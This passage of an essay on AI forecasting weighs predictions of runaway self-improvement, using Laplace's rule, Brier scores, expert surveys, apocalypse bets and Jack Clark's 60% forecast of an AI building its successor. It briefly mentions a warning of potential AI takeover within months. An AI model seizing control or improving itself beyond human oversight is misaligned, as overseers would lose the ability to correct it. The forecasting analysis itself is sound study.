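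Reaching or missing a milestone can raise or lower the odds much further. The artificial scientist on OpenCog's roadmap hadn't appeared by the end of 2018, which was a strong sign that full AGI wouldn't arrive by 2021 either.

Armstrong and Sotala separate progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. Managers are often good at estimating how long grind will take, provided they are not too close to the project. Insight, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, is much harder to schedule. They conclude that a forecast based on grind deserves belief only if it comes with a good case that grind is all AI needs. Friedenbach mostly asserted this, while Clark gives evidence for it and says what would change his mind.

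### Private evidence and interested forecasters

Private evidence can be good, but other people need a reason to believe it. METR's judgement about Anthropic deserves considerably more weight than Friedenbach's confidence in his unpublished design, because METR was examining somebody else's work. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let others check the evidence Anthropic redacted.

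Readers can also easily count the same private evidence twice. Mowshowitz asks why METR's report surprised anyone, when people inside the companies had been saying loudly for some time that what they knew was alarming. He is right that outsiders could have listened earlier, but the employees and METR were looking at much of the same data. Someone who had already moved their forecast because of the employees' warnings shouldn't move it by the full amount again because of the report.

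Clark's interest in Anthropic's success doesn't make his argument wrong. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining the same words coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. Clark's list of public benchmarks would be as convincing from either of them, because anyone can look up the scores. His figure of 60% would be less convincing, because it depends on his judgement of where the trends lead. The same exercise works on LeCun, whose company is building an alternative to language models.

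A forecast deserves a little extra weight when it goes against the forecaster's earlier position. Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. He still thinks this limitation is real, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Vague end points and bets nobody can collect

Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a series of surveys, AI researchers estimated the year by which each of two milestones would have a 50% chance of being reached. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" when they can do the same for every occupation. An occupation is arguably just a complicated task, so the two estimates should have been fairly close. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* gives the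 results.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Answers to two versions of nearly the same question differed by 69 to 104 years, which suggests that many of them had no settled date in mind.

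Companies' forecasts can be just as hard to pin down. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that some of Anthropic's statements seemed to mean a probability above 50%, while others were harder to interpret. It expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but warned that this could take time to establish if the company kept its strongest models to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This urgent warning has no probability attached, so nobody could score it if no takeover happened in that time.

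Betting forces people to agree on terms, but it fails for the most extreme forecasts because a person who bets on catastrophe can't collect if they win. When Friedenbach predicted a hard takeoff, Muehlhauser wrote that he needed "a practical way to make apocalypse bets".

One way round this is for the sceptic to give the believer, say, $100 now, and for the believer to pay back a larger sum in 2030 if there has been no takeoff. Leaving interest aside, a believer who gives takeoff a 60% chance should be willing to owe up to $250, and a sceptic who gives it 10% should want at least $111. Both should accept any figure in between. But the believer expects money to be worthless by then, so the sceptic still has to trust the believer to save enough to pay.

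### Clark's 60%

An ordinary bet could settle Clark's forecast, because courts and banks could still be working after an AI builds its successor. But the forecast needs a clearer end point. In January 2029, a company might have a model that had run every stage of training while people approved the spending and chose between its proposals. Clark might say that the model "could plausibly" build its successor alone, and a sceptic might object that it never had. Both could accept a test that gives the model only computing power and an instruction to build something better, then compares the result with the original on measures fixed in advance.

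Laplace's rule gives less than a 4% chance for the roughly two years and eight months from May 2026 to the end of 2028. To raise that to 60%, the evidence would have to be about 40 times more likely if Clark is right than if he is wrong. If we instead count effort, and assume it doubles every ten years, the starting chance is 17% and the evidence has to be only about seven times more likely. The engineering tests and METR's assessment could plausibly be that strong, but it is much less clear that they reach a factor of 40.

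The forecast has fewer steps than the full argument because it doesn't require acceleration. AI has to master the engineering, it has to have enough judgement or manage without it, and a company has to put everything together by the deadline. To reach 60%, the probabilities of these three steps need to average about 84%. Somebody who gives the engineering and the assembly 95% each and judgement 60% gets 54%, which is close to Clark's figure. Lowering judgement to one in three gives 30%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about judgement, where AI did badly in the 2026 experiments with open-ended research.

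Clark's estimates also imply how he should revise them if no such system exists by the end of 2027. He gives a 30% chance to one arriving by then and another 30% to one arriving in 2028. Ruling out the first 30% leaves 70%, so on 1 January 2028 he should put the chance of one arriving that year at 43% (30/70). He would need new evidence to justify still saying 60%.

He also said that he did not expect it in 2026, which looks right with a few weeks of the year left. Since he wrote, METR's assessment has added support for his view, and his dates are now more cautious than the AI Futures Project's. That makes 60% defensible, but slightly different inputs could make 25% just as defensible.

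### Confident denials

People who say that runaway self-improvement won't happen soon have the better record so far. Everyone who said "not in the next ten years" at least ten years ago was right. But this record is poor evidence that they would recognise when it was close, because anyone could have been right just as often by repeating the same prediction every year, without any skill.

Sceptics also gain very little by making a strong denial even stronger. By the Brier score, a sceptic who goes from 10% to 1% improves their score by about 0.01 if the predicted event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.17 if it does. To go from Laplace's 12% for the next ten years down to 1%, they need evidence that is about 14 times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong. The slow results on open-ended research support their view, but it would be hard to argue that this evidence is that strong,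 particularly after a year in which several careful forecasters turned out to be too cautious.

Predicting that runaway improvement won't happen also means multiplying probabilities, because every route to it has to fail. If language models, a new insight and some method nobody has thought of each have an independent 10% chance of causing runaway improvement by 2036, the chance that at least one does is about 27%.

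Naam is sceptical but not overconfident, and his estimate of how much stronger the feedback loop would have to be gives others something to measure. The estimate would be easier to score if he also said how likely he thinks the loop is to reach that strength, and by when.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale, and argues that it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans. It has become very hard to deny that AI is doing a growing share of AI research, but how fast AI will advance is still open to serious doubt. A sceptic can therefore accept the direction and still give a runaway by 2030 fairly low odds.
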